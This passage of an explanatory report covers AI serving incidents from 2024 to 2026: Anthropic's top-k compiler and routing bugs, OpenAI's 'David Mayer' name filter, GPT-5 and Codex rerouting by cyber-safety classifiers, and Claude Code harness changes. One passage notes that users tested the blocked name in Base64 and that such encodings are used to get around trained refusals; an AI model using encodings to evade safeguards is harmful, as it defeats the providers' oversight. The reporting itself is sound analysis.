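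In late August, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that dealt with the mismatch. (The postmortem gives the date as both 25 and 26 August. The 26th seems more likely, since the status notice also gives it and the postmortem's timeline mentions deployments on both days.) The engineers believed they had fixed the root cause, so they removed the December workaround. They did not know that it had also been hiding a separate fault in an operation called approximate top-k.

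An exact search for the $k$ largest numbers in a list can be slow on these chips, which is why a company might accept an approximation. *Faster Approx. Top-K* (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) timed both kinds of search in a different part of a language model, on one type of TPU. Finding the top 2 percent of a list exactly took 27 times as long as the matrix multiplication that produced the list, and finding them approximately took nine times as long as the multiplication.

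Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-KNN*, describe the method Anthropic was using. It divides the list into bins, keeps only the largest number in each bin, and sorts those. With 200,000 tokens and 800 bins, there are only 800 numbers left to sort. The method makes a mistake when two of the $k$ largest numbers fall into the same bin, because it then discards the smaller one. If the numbers are spread over $L$ bins at random, the token ranked $j$ survives as long as none of the $j-1$ likelier tokens is in its bin:

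$$P(\text{token } j \text{ survives}) = \left(\frac{L-1}{L}\right)^{j-1}$$

With 800 bins, the token ranked 41st has a 95.1 percent chance of surviving, and the one ranked second has a 99.9 percent chance. For the most likely token, the exponent is zero and the chance is exactly 100 percent, because no other token in its bin can rank above it.

Chern and colleagues used the figure for the lowest-ranked token, $j = k$, as an estimate for the whole list. They recommend about $(k-1)/(1-r)$ bins to reach a recall of $r$, where recall is the share of the true top $k$ that the method finds. For 41 tokens and a recall of 0.95, that comes to 800 bins. JAX, the programming library that provides the operation, also uses 0.95 as its default target. Samaga and colleagues later showed that about half as many bins are enough, because the older estimate treats two top tokens in one bin as if both were lost.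 Anthropic hasn't published its settings.

When the approximation works, it usually omits only a few unlikely tokens, and Anthropic had good reason to think that this wouldn't harm the answers. But on TPUs it returned completely wrong results under certain conditions, sometimes leaving out the most likely token. No arrangement of bins could cause that error. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, which suggested that the fault lay in how the compiler translated it for TPUs.

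When "honey" disappears from the "Bees make" example, the probabilities of the other four tokens add up to 0.20, so the engine divides each by 0.20 to make the total 1 again.

| Next token | Correct probability | Probability without "honey" |
|---|---|---|
| honey | 0.80 | 0 |
| wax | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| a | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| nests | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| gravel | 0.005 | 0.025 |

The probability of "gravel" rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 40, and top-p no longer removes it. At a threshold of 0.99, top-p used to exclude "gravel" because the first four tokens added up to 0.995. Without "honey", the three tokens ahead of "gravel" add up to only 0.975, so the engine has to include "gravel" to pass the threshold.

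Each remaining token becomes $1/(1-p)$ times as likely, where $p$ is the probability of the lost one. Here that is a factor of five. If the lost token had had a probability of 99.9 percent, the factor would be a thousand, and the engine would have to choose among tokens to which the model had given almost no probability. The bug did the most damage where one token was far more likely than the rest. Although "Bees make wax" is still a good start to a sentence, a computer program often allows only one next token, so a wrong choice is more likely to break it. Many of the complaints were about code, but the compiler bug can't explain most of them, because Anthropic confirmed it only in Haiku 3.5, and the complaints that made the news were mainly about larger models.

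The bug was also hard to study because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It changed when engineers altered the operations before or after top-k or turned on debugging tools. Compilers often merge neighboring operations into one kernel. Samaga and colleagues describe doing this with the first stage of top-k and the multiplication before it. Changing a neighboring operation can therefore also change the instructions for top-k, which may be why the bug appeared and disappeared. Because batch sizes vary with traffic, a prompt could fail on one request and work on the next.

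Anthropic observed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code from that model on 4 September. It withdrew the code from Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user complaints that fitted the same bug. It also withdrew the code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers never reproduced the bug there. In its status notices, Anthropic listed Sonnet 4 among the affected models on 9 September and announced on 12 September that it had identified an effect on Opus 3. It was less definite in its later postmortem, where it says only that it believes the bug could have affected some requests to those two models.

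The engineers had rejected exact top-k because it was slow, but while investigating they found that it had become faster. As a lasting fix, they replaced the approximation with exact top-k, moved some other operations to fp32, and accepted a small loss of efficiency. Because exact top-k can include slightly different tokens near the top-p threshold, Anthropic advised that in rare cases customers might want to adjust their top-p setting. Anthropic also worked with the XLA team on the compiler bug.

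### Why the bugs took weeks to find

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations on a change, measures its speed, has engineers try it by hand, and releases it to a small "canary" group first. The benchmarks missed the decline users were reporting. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on evaluations whose scores vary by chance.

A rare fault barely changes an average benchmark score. Suppose a model normally scores 80 percent, but only 40 percent on a wrong server. If 0.8 percent of the questions go to wrong servers, the overall score drops to 79.7 percent, which nobody would notice among the usual fluctuations. Even this small drop occurs only if the test questions pass through the same router as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, and gives the load-balancing error as an example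 of what this should catch.

Claude's benchmark scores also held up because it could recover from isolated mistakes. In the ChatGPT episode of 2024, one wrong word often led to more until the whole answer was gibberish. Claude's errors were apparently sparse enough to avoid this. If a stray character breaks a program, Claude may run the program, read the error message and delete the character. A benchmark that checks only the finished program would record a success, even though a person watching would have seen Claude make a foolish mistake and spend several minutes fixing it.

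Users' conversations would have been better evidence, but Anthropic's internal rules limit when staff may read them, particularly if the user hasn't submitted them as feedback. Without the full prompt and answer, engineers often couldn't reproduce the problem. One commenter on Hacker News welcomed the rules but worried that users might click the thumbs-down button without realizing that it sends Anthropic the whole conversation. Others replied that a message warns users before they submit.

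The public complaints contradicted each other. On 30 August, someone using Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own platform might have been sent to the wrong server, received corrupted output, or possibly hit the compiler bug. A Haiku 3.5 user could have been affected only by the compiler bug. For Opus 4.1 users, the corruption had ended two days earlier. Almost nobody on Vertex AI had any trouble. The reports had no model, platform or symptom in common, and to Anthropic the problem looked like random degradation.

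Skepticism about the complaints was reasonable too. The Decoder reports that some users attributed the problems to other users' overly long conversations or overly complicated programs. Willison found the first notice notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. A company could not practically investigate every complaint on Reddit that its model was stupid.

The clearest missed opportunity came on 29 August, when negative reports spiked on the same day as the load-balancing change. Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two because the change looked ordinary and the company had no good way to match complaints to recent updates. That day, it was also telling customers that it had already withdrawn a faulty update that affected Opus 4.1. Having one good explanation may have made it harder to suspect another, though Anthropic doesn't mention this.

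### Remedies and the case for simpler tests

Besides testing in production, Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that can more reliably distinguish a working implementation from a broken one. It added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process, so Thai characters in an English answer should trigger an alarm before an update is released. It is also building tools to investigate users' reports without compromising their privacy. It asked people to keep reporting problems because specific examples had helped it isolate the bugs.

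InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks that one piece of code gives the right answers for known inputs. The code Anthropic published to demonstrate the compiler bug only prints its results for a person to look at. Hearn thought Anthropic was responding with more evaluations of the whole model when it should have been testing the parts.

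He has a strong case for the compiler bug. A working approximate top-k always keeps the largest number, so a test could check whether the result contains it. A single failure would prove a fault, without the need to average over thousands of answers. However, the bug depended on the batch size and the neighboring operations, so a test of top-k alone might have passed every time. The engineers would have had to run the check inside the complete program at many batch sizes. Unit tests would have helped less with the routing bug, which became serious because of how the load balancer behaved with real traffic.

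### Praise, complaints and loose ends

Most engineers who commented were sympathetic. InfoQ quotes Clive Chan of OpenAI, who congratulated the people who found the bugs and wrote them up. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running Claude on three families of chips was worth the effect on development speed and customers. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, apologized on LinkedIn and said the company had already struggled with capacity and reliability for much of July and August. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, welcomed the detail but thought the company's reputation for serving its models reliably had suffered.

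Many customers were less forgiving. I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a developer's blog post, criticized the notice of 9 September for coming so late. Kellogg appreciated the postmortem but called it the "minimum level of transparency". On Hacker News, a subscriber who paid $200 a month objected that Anthropic had offered no credits for the bad weeks. Another commenter suggested telling users which type of hardware had produced each answer, even if only as A, B or C, so that they could compare their experiences. Such labels would have been useful here, because the corruption and compiler bugs occurred only on TPUs.

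The postmortem also omits the share of requests affected by two of the three bugs, giving it only for the routing bug. A commenter called the omission "sneaky". Without those figures, outsiders can't tell even roughly how often the compiler bug spoiled Haiku 3.5's answers.

Some users doubted that Anthropic had found every problem. One on Hacker News, who particularly distrusted the load-balancing fix, said that Claude Code's quality still dropped at around noon Eastern time. This is only one person's impression, but it is plausible. Anthropic says that it never reduces quality because of demand or the time of day, but that statement is about its intentions. The compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, so a similar bug can make answers worse at busy hours without anyone intending it.

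A larger question remains about Opus 4.1. On 9 September, Anthropic was still investigating complaints about that model, as it also told The Decoder, but the only bug in the postmortem that affected Opus 4.1 had ended on 28 August. The later complaints may have been about the three days in August when that bug was active, about ordinary mistakes that people noticed more after weeks of bad news, or about a fourth bug. Anthropic attributes the problems its users reported to "infrastructure bugs alone", but it could not have established this for every complaint, because its engineers were unable to read most of the conversations.

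## Router and filter faults that looked like weaker models or censorship

Claude's routing bug sent requests to the wrong servers. In several episodes at OpenAI, a router sent requests to a different model or a filter blocked the answer, and users mistook the result for a weaker model or censorship.

### The name ChatGPT would not write

On 26 November 2024, someone asked on Reddit why ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer", and many more people tried it that weekend. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT began to answer "Who is David Mayer?", then stopped, deleted its text and showed the message "I'm unable to produce a response." 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that typing the name anywhere in a prompt also ended the chat, and that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, produced the same error.

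Many users suspected censorship. Some on Reddit thought OpenAI was protecting David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but nobody produced evidence for it. A user in the developer forum thread *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name* theorized that terrorists had used the same name, that ChatGPT might therefore call an influential person a terrorist, and that OpenAI had rushed out a filter to prevent that.

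The same user tested the name in Base64, a standard way of rewriting text in a limited set of characters, which turns "David Mayer" into "RGF2aWQgTWF5ZXI=". ChatGPT handled the name in this form without trouble, which suggested that a separate program was looking for the ordinary spelling. The test isn't conclusive, because people have also used such encodings to get around refusals that a model learned in training. The deleted text is better evidence. A model can't delete text it has already produced, so some other software must have removed it.

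Users were mainly asking who wanted the name blocked. OpenAI at first said only that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. On 3 December, it told the Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", according to another report in the AI Incident Database. The two statements are compatible, since OpenAI may have had a policy of blocking certain names and may have included this one by mistake.

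The other names support this reading. After OpenAI unblocked David Mayer, The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several names still caused the error, including those of the professors and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. OpenAI had an obvious reason to be careful about Hood. Fortune (2023) reported that he was considering a defamation suit because ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes. But OpenAI declined to discuss individual cases, so we can only guess why it blocked him. It also never identified the tool or explained why the tool flagged "David Mayer".

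A filter like this is crude even when it blocks the right name, because it affects everyone who shares that name. Someone might also abuse it by putting a blocked name on a web page, which might stop ChatGPT from summarizing the page.

### The broken switcher on GPT-5's first day

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to VentureBeat, it had four variants (regular, mini, nano and pro) and an optional thinking mode for harder problems, and an automatic router chose among them for each prompt. Users who expected a great advance found the answers disappointing.

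The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the "autoswitcher" had been broken for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He didn't say where prompts went in the meantime. Presumably many hard questions went to a fast, non-reasoning variant, and people with easy questions noticed little.

In the same post, Altman said that OpenAI was also adjusting the switcher's "decision boundary", which apparently means the line between prompts that get the thinking mode and prompts that don't. Because OpenAI was repairing a fault and changing this setting at nearly the same time, a user who found GPT-5 smarter on 8 August couldn't know which had helped. Altman gave no figures for the length of the failure or the number of prompts affected, and his post is the only evidence that the switcher broke.

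The router fault explains only part of the anger. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, treats the router as the main cause. But the angriest post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* came from someone grieving for GPT-4o, the older model that GPT-5 had replaced. The post called the launch "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history". OpenAI had removed GPT-4o on purpose, and brought it back within days. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) adds a third cause, years of grand promises that would have made almost any real product a letdown.

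Altman promised that ChatGPT would show more clearly which model was answering. A year later, users accused OpenAI of showing the wrong model name.

### Codex requests that went to an older model

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI launched with its precautions for "High" cybersecurity capability (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 2026). *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords. Classifiers also monitor the conversation, and if they detect suspicious activity, the system sends the request to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking.

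In the Hacker News post *Ask HN* (2026), a developer reported that Codex suddenly became much slower and felt different on 12 February, after they had been using it since the morning. The developer turned on detailed logging and found that a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex, which was back the next day. The developer had also gone through OpenAI's identity check, so it isn't clear whether that check or a change on OpenAI's side restored access.

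OpenAI's documentation confirms that this kind of substitution was deliberate. According to *Cyber Safety*, the checks applied to whole accounts, and people who lost access could regain it by joining the Trusted Access program. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

Whether the system reroutes one request or the whole account matters a great deal to someone wrongly flagged. Suppose a classifier flags one harmless request in a thousand at random, and a developer sends 500 requests a week. If the system reroutes only the flagged request, the developer gets the weaker model about once every two weeks. If one flag moves the whole account, the developer has a 39 percent chance of losing GPT-5.3-Codex in the first week. After that, even a question about the color of a button goes to the older model, which makes the change very hard to recognize as a security measure.

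OpenAI had also started rerouting users when only a test version of the Codex command-line program displayed a notice. A message apparently from OpenAI, quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, promised notices in the other versions. Under the API rules quoted in the same thread, a flagged request would return an error, which would alert the customer, but a Codex subscriber could get an ordinary-looking answer from a weaker model. One participant complained that "your choice is not really your choice" and suspected OpenAI of secretly testing different models on its users.

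This comes close to nerfing, because OpenAI deliberately gave some paying users a weaker model. It had documented the practice, but many of them would have learned of it only by reading logs or the documentation. *Cyber Safety* doesn't give a count of affected users, and it remains unclear how many of them the classifier flagged wrongly. OpenAI does write there that it was continuing to "calibrate policies and classifiers", so the settings weren't final, but it doesn't say that the classifier was more sensitive than intended.

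### A policy and its faulty execution

If a provider's policy is to reroute suspicious requests to a weaker model, rerouting a developer's request for help repairing a login page is an error in carrying out that policy. Such errors are easy to mistake for the policy itself because even a good classifier can flag mostly innocent people when real misuse is rare.

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 accounts misuse the model, and the classifier catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other accounts.

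| Accounts | Rerouted | Not rerouted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing the model | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

About 92 percent of the rerouted accounts are legitimate. The company may have known this in advance and decided that stopping 90 attackers justified rerouting 999 legitimate users. If so, those users' objection is to that decision.

Suppose a software update then accidentally raises the rate of wrong flags to 5 percent. The number of legitimate accounts rerouted rises to 4,995. This serving fault caused the extra 3,996, and fixing it would restore those accounts but not the original 999. The account holders can't tell which group they are in, because they all get the same weaker model.

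To tell a filter bug from a policy, outsiders need to know what error rate the company expected, and companies rarely publish it. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter cyber safeguards would cause friction for harmless users, and it lets them retry on a weaker model. A wrong flag under those rules is a known side effect of the policy. The David Mayer case is clearer because OpenAI said its tool shouldn't have flagged the name.

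### Signs of substitution in ChatGPT, spring 2026

ChatGPT attaches technical details to its answers that most people never see. They include the name of the selected model and, in a field called "resolved_model_slug", what appears to be the name of the model the router actually chose. Users can find these details in their exported data or by recording the traffic between their browser and the server.

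In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from spring 2026, a translator reported a sudden change in tone and style. The exported data listed GPT-5.5 Thinking as the selected model and GPT-5.4 Thinking as the resolved model for every message. Another subscriber had the same problem for two weeks, and let a subscription lapse and bought a new one to see if that would help. A user eventually wrote that OpenAI seemed to have fixed the "bug", but no one in the thread explained the cause.

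Around then, OpenAI did admit that GPT-5.5 had been performing worse for some users. AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, a minor site's comparison of two troubled launches, reports that Thibault Sottiaux made the admission on 15 May. He leads Codex, and the translator was using ChatGPT, so this may have had nothing to do with the translator's trouble.

Some mismatches were brief. A subscriber in *Web & Mobile App* chose GPT-5.5 Pro just after upgrading to the $200 plan and got answers from GPT-5.3 mini, a much smaller model, but the problem soon went away. The router may have still been using an old record of the subscriber's plan. In this case, at least, ChatGPT showed the smaller model's name when the user hovered over the retry button.

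### GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller model behind the label

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. The next day, a subscriber complained to customer support that requests for Pro, the most expensive setting, were going to GPT-5.5-mini. In the thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), the subscriber describes spending $500 on new subscriptions without solving the problem. A friend's account worked normally on the same device for five days, so the cause was probably in the subscriber's accounts.

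Others in the thread posted server data with the same mismatch. One subscriber gave the same difficult prompt to five ChatGPT settings and had the answers ranked before revealing which setting produced each one. Pro came last, behind even Instant, which is meant for quick replies. The ranking is weak evidence by itself, because Pro would have a one in five chance of finishing last in a random order, but it fits the server data.

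By 12 August, a subscriber to the cheaper Plus plan had reported the same substitution in *ChatGPT is silently downgrading to mini models*. Complaints increased after 19 August. People said that Sol answered complex questions almost at once, skipped instructions and claimed that uploaded files were missing. A log in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* shows that a request on 23 August for GPT-5.6 with extended thinking was routed to GPT-5.5-mini. ChatGPT displayed no notice of a usage limit or a switch. Another user hovered over an answer and saw the label "5.6 Sol used", although the server data attributed the answer to the mini model.

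Some of the other evidence was much weaker. In *All my GPT-5.6 windows reverted to 5.5 Thinking for 3 days*, a user inferred a downgrade mainly from what the model called itself. A model cannot inspect its own weights to find out which version it is and can easily give the wrong name.

Many users decided that OpenAI was saving money. One suspected it had moved computing power to developing new models. Another, in a thread called *Issue*, wondered whether the company was quietly cheating a few customers at a time to avoid a general outcry. According to a user's account in *August 26 Update*, OpenAI explained that a regression (a fault introduced by a software change) had unintentionally moved about 3 percent of Pro and Thinking turns to GPT-5.5-mini. OpenAI fixed the fault on 25 August. This report has only customers' paraphrases of OpenAI's explanation, though more than one thread gives the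 3 percent figure.

One customer's timing supports the explanation. The person who posted the 23 August log last saw the fault at about 1 p.m. on 26 August in Shanghai and found it gone by 5:30 p.m. In California, that was between 10 p.m. on 25 August and 2:30 the next morning, about when a fix released on the 25th might have reached everyone.

As with Claude's misrouting, the fault probably affected some users much more than the average of 3 percent of turns. Several users got the smaller model repeatedly for days, which would almost never happen if the router had picked turns at random at that rate, though those users may have had a different problem.

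One user in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* had been getting the mini model without explanation for four days when a banner warned of suspicious activity and said that someone else might be using the account. The user insisted that this was a false alarm, turned off a VPN (a service that hides a person's location), followed all the instructions and still got the mini model. A new account with a new subscription had no banner, but its answers also arrived without any thinking.

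Someone apparently from OpenAI's support staff later replied in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* that the team had "worked on improving this behaviour", but that OpenAI may temporarily limit access to some models because of account activity, even for paying subscribers. The writer declined to describe the checks, warned that the limits were "not something that will completely stop" and closed the thread.

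There were probably two ways to end up with GPT-5.5-mini that August. The regression was a serving fault, which OpenAI says it repaired. The account checks are a policy, presumably against shared or stolen accounts, and they can flag the wrong people. Both can put the same smaller model behind the same label. OpenAI hasn't said how many people either one affected, or whether the reports from July had the same cause as those from late August. Subscribers also asked whether answers from the mini model had counted against their Pro allowance, and the closing reply didn't address that.

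The lack of a clear public notice made the suspicion worse. On 14 August, OpenAI posted a status entry about malformed answers from GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026). *August 26 Update*, written by a user, lists status entries from the following week about Thinking mode errors and login problems, but none about routing. A mini model that answers promptly in good English may not trigger the alarms that catch malformed text, which could be why OpenAI took so long to notice.

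Repairing the router didn't end the complaints. In *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, a Plus subscriber compared an old ChatGPT task that had run for 102 minutes with recent ones that kept stopping after 1,541 to 1,564 seconds, often with the work unfinished. A Pro subscriber's failed task had lasted 1,554 seconds, within the same range. The server data for the Plus subscriber's tasks listed the real GPT-5.6 as the model, so misrouting couldn't have been the reason. A time limit of about 26 minutes seems likely, but whether OpenAI set one deliberately is unknown.

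In September, *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems* described the same fast, careless answers and suggested that a smaller model might have written them, but couldn't verify which model had.

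## Claude Code in March and April 2026: two deliberate changes and one bug

In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and too quick to edit files. In a postmortem published on 23 April, Anthropic blamed three changes to the harness, the software around the model. Two of the changes worked as designed but made Claude's work worse, and the third had a bug.

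| Change | In effect | Models | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Setting change |
| Old reasoning deleted on every turn after an idle hour, instead of once | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Serving fault |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Setting change |

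The bug counts as a serving fault because the harness handles the model's inputs, but Anthropic says its API and inference layer were unaffected. The postmortem doesn't mention the model's weights, though InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that they hadn't changed. If so, a customer who sent the same request directly to the API in February and in April should have noticed no difference.

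### Less thinking by default

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much Claude thinks before it answers. When Opus 4.6 came out in February, Claude Code set it to high by default. Claude then sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and the extra thinking used up people's usage limits. In Anthropic's tests, Claude did slightly worse on most tasks at medium effort but was much faster, so the company made medium the default on 4 March. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code (bcherny on Hacker News), gives the date as 3 March.

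A dialog in the program explained the change, and Anthropic later added startup notices and a selector. Most users kept the default anyway. Some evidently missed the dialog. One person who replied to Cherny learned of the change only after the quality "nosedived", and lost about a day's work.

Anthropic now calls the change the wrong tradeoff and says it reversed it on 7 April. But VentureBeat (2026) reports that the release notes for that day list only API, cloud, Team and Enterprise customers, so individual subscribers may have stayed on medium for longer. Anthropic also denied that a shortage of computing power caused the change, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

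### What the caching bug deleted

Like Codex, Claude Code resends the whole conversation with every request, and the server caches its results for the earlier part. In a Hacker News thread started by 6keZbCECT2uB, Cherny explained that normally everything except the latest message comes from the cache. After an hour of inactivity, the cache expires and the server has to process the entire conversation, which can exceed 900,000 tokens in extreme cases.

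Anthropic wanted to make that first request after a break smaller. A conversation includes Claude's reasoning from earlier turns, and since the cache was lost anyway, the harness could delete the old reasoning without wasting any stored results. It was supposed to do this once, but because of the bug, every later request in the session also had the API keep only the most recent block of reasoning.

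Suppose a programmer asks Claude why a shop's invoices have the wrong date. In turn 1, Claude works out that the program stores London time even though the shop is in Tokyo. In turn 2, it corrects the invoices, and the programmer then goes to lunch for 70 minutes. The table shows which reasoning Claude can see at the start of each turn, assuming that deleted reasoning stays deleted.

| Turn | As designed | With the bug |
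|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Turn 1 | Turn 1 |
| 3 (after lunch) | Turn 2 | Turn 2 |
| 4 | Turns 2 and 3 | Turn 3 |
| 5 | Turns 2 to 4 | Turn 4 |
| 6 | Turns 2 to 5 | Turn 5 |

In turn 3, the programmer asks Claude to correct the reminder emails too. Claude considers changing a date function that the whole program shares, realizes this would break payroll, and converts the dates in the email code instead. In turn 4, it does the same for the receipts, and its reasoning is mostly about their layout.

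In turn 5, the programmer mentions that the order page is also wrong. Claude can still see the messages, the files it has read and the edits it has made, but not its reasons for those edits. The same correction in three places now looks clumsy, so Claude changes the shared function and breaks payroll. When the programmer complains in turn 6, Claude has to work out again what it already knew in turn 3. To the programmer, it seems to have forgotten its own decisions.

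If a user typed a correction while Claude was still using a tool, the harness treated the correction as a new turn and deleted even the reasoning behind the unfinished work.

### Why the limits ran out

The deletions also made requests take more computation. A server can reuse a cached prompt only up to the first point where the new prompt differs from it. When the harness removed a block of reasoning, the server had to process everything after that point again.

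According to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post by a developer who builds on Claude Code, reading tokens from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price, while storing them for an hour costs twice the normal price. If a prompt has 200,000 tokens and all but 4,000 come from the cache, the request costs as much as 27,600 ordinary input tokens. If none come from the cache, it costs as much as 400,000, which is more than 14 times as much.

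That is the worst case. The deleted block was usually near the end of the conversation, so a server that could reuse everything before the block would have lost much less. Anthropic doesn't say how large the misses were, but it believes they explain the complaints about limits.

Limits also ran out faster for other reasons. On 26 March, the day the bug appeared, Anthropic announced that session limits would shrink on weekday mornings, Pacific time, and expected about 7 percent of users to hit limits they wouldn't have hit before. A user who analyzed nearly 120,000 API calls found that since early March the cache had often lasted five minutes instead of an hour. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic confirmed that the company had made a deliberate change on 6 March, but disputed that it made Claude Code more expensive overall. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists another fault, fixed on 14 April, which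 gave subscribers the five-minute cache if they had turned off usage reporting.

Sumner had confirmed the deliberate change of 6 March, which came 20 days before the bug and could have drained limits in that time. *Thinking Depth Regression* therefore goes too far in concluding from the postmortem that the change wasn't responsible.

### How the bug got through

The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It caused problems only after a session had been idle for an hour, and few tests leave a session idle that long. Anthropic calls this a corner case, but it was normal use for some customers. When Willison commented on Anthropic's findings, he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he typed more prompts into old sessions than new ones.

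Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One tested message queuing on the server and ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displays thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. As a result, engineers didn't see the problem even when they tested the version that customers used. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the bug's cause, and it doesn't explain how either experiment interfered.

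Afterwards, Anthropic had two Claude models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. One bug is a very small test, but the company now plans to give its automated reviewer more of the surrounding code. It also promised that more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code.

### The 25-word limit

Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April and tends to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm.

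While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The engineers took the line out on 20 April.

The new model and the new line had arrived on the same day, so a customer who disliked the results couldn't tell which was responsible. The engineers could separate the two effects because Opus 4.6 got worse by the same amount with the same line. The size of the effect in daily work is much less certain, because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation and says the line hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes.

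It also doesn't explain why shorter remarks would lead to worse code. Claude's remarks between tool calls may serve as notes. They become part of the prompt for the next step, so a 25-word limit leaves Claude with less to work from.

InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after the announced reversal, and who got better results with a script that countered them. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because the script targeted five different habits at once.

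Anthropic has since promised to test every system prompt change on each model separately and to gradually release changes that might lower intelligence. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits.

### An audit of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed complaint came on 2 April, three weeks before the postmortem. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, wrote on GitHub that people could no longer trust Claude Code with complex engineering. She based this on her analysis of 6,852 session files, which contained 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls.

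The logs in this audit seem to have come from Laurenzo's colleague Ben Vanik, although InfoQ calls it Laurenzo's audit. Vanik posted the full text, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), and describes the data as his own. Claude wrote the text. The logged sessions ran from 30 January to 1 April and came from four programming projects.

The first problem was measuring reasoning that the logs no longer showed. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening his own logs and finding a 600-character signature with no text. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), this signature contains a Claude 4 model's full reasoning in encrypted form, so longer reasoning should produce a longer signature. In the 7,146 blocks where Vanik had both the text and the signature,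 their lengths had a correlation of 0.971 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), so the signature gives a good estimate of the missing text's length.

| Period | Estimated median length of reasoning | What Anthropic had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February | 2,200 characters | |
| Late February | 720 characters | Let Opus 4.6 decide how long to think (9 February) |
| 1 to 5 March | 560 characters | Lowered the default effort (3 or 4 March) |
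| From 12 March | 600 characters | Hid the reasoning from users (5 to 12 March) |

The audit links the decline in quality to the hiding of the reasoning. Cherny replied that this change affected only the display. He wrote that Claude still thought as much as before, but Claude Code saved time by no longer fetching summaries of the thinking. He suspected that the missing text had skewed the analysis. The audit's estimates support his main point, because they are about the same before and after the reasoning was hidden.

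They also make the postmortem's explanation harder to accept, because more than 90 percent of the fall had happened by late February, before any of Anthropic's three changes. Cherny attributed the fall to adaptive thinking and the lower default effort, but the lower default came too late to cause most of it. Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think on each turn, became the default on 9 February with the launch of Opus 4.6. Some of the sessions before that date may therefore have used an older model, and the audit doesn't separate its results by model.

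### Reading less, editing more

Claude also checked less before editing. In the logs, it read 6.6 files per edit until 12 February, but only 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 percent. Less thinking could plausibly have caused this.

However, Vanik's work had also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March he moved to between five and ten or more, across ten projects. The ratio of reads to edits also fell from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second, when he was still happy with Claude, so it evidently depends on the task. The good period is also a small sample, with about 1,160 edits compared with about 14,900 in the bad period, as calculated from the audit's percentages.

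Some of the most striking figures are unreliable:

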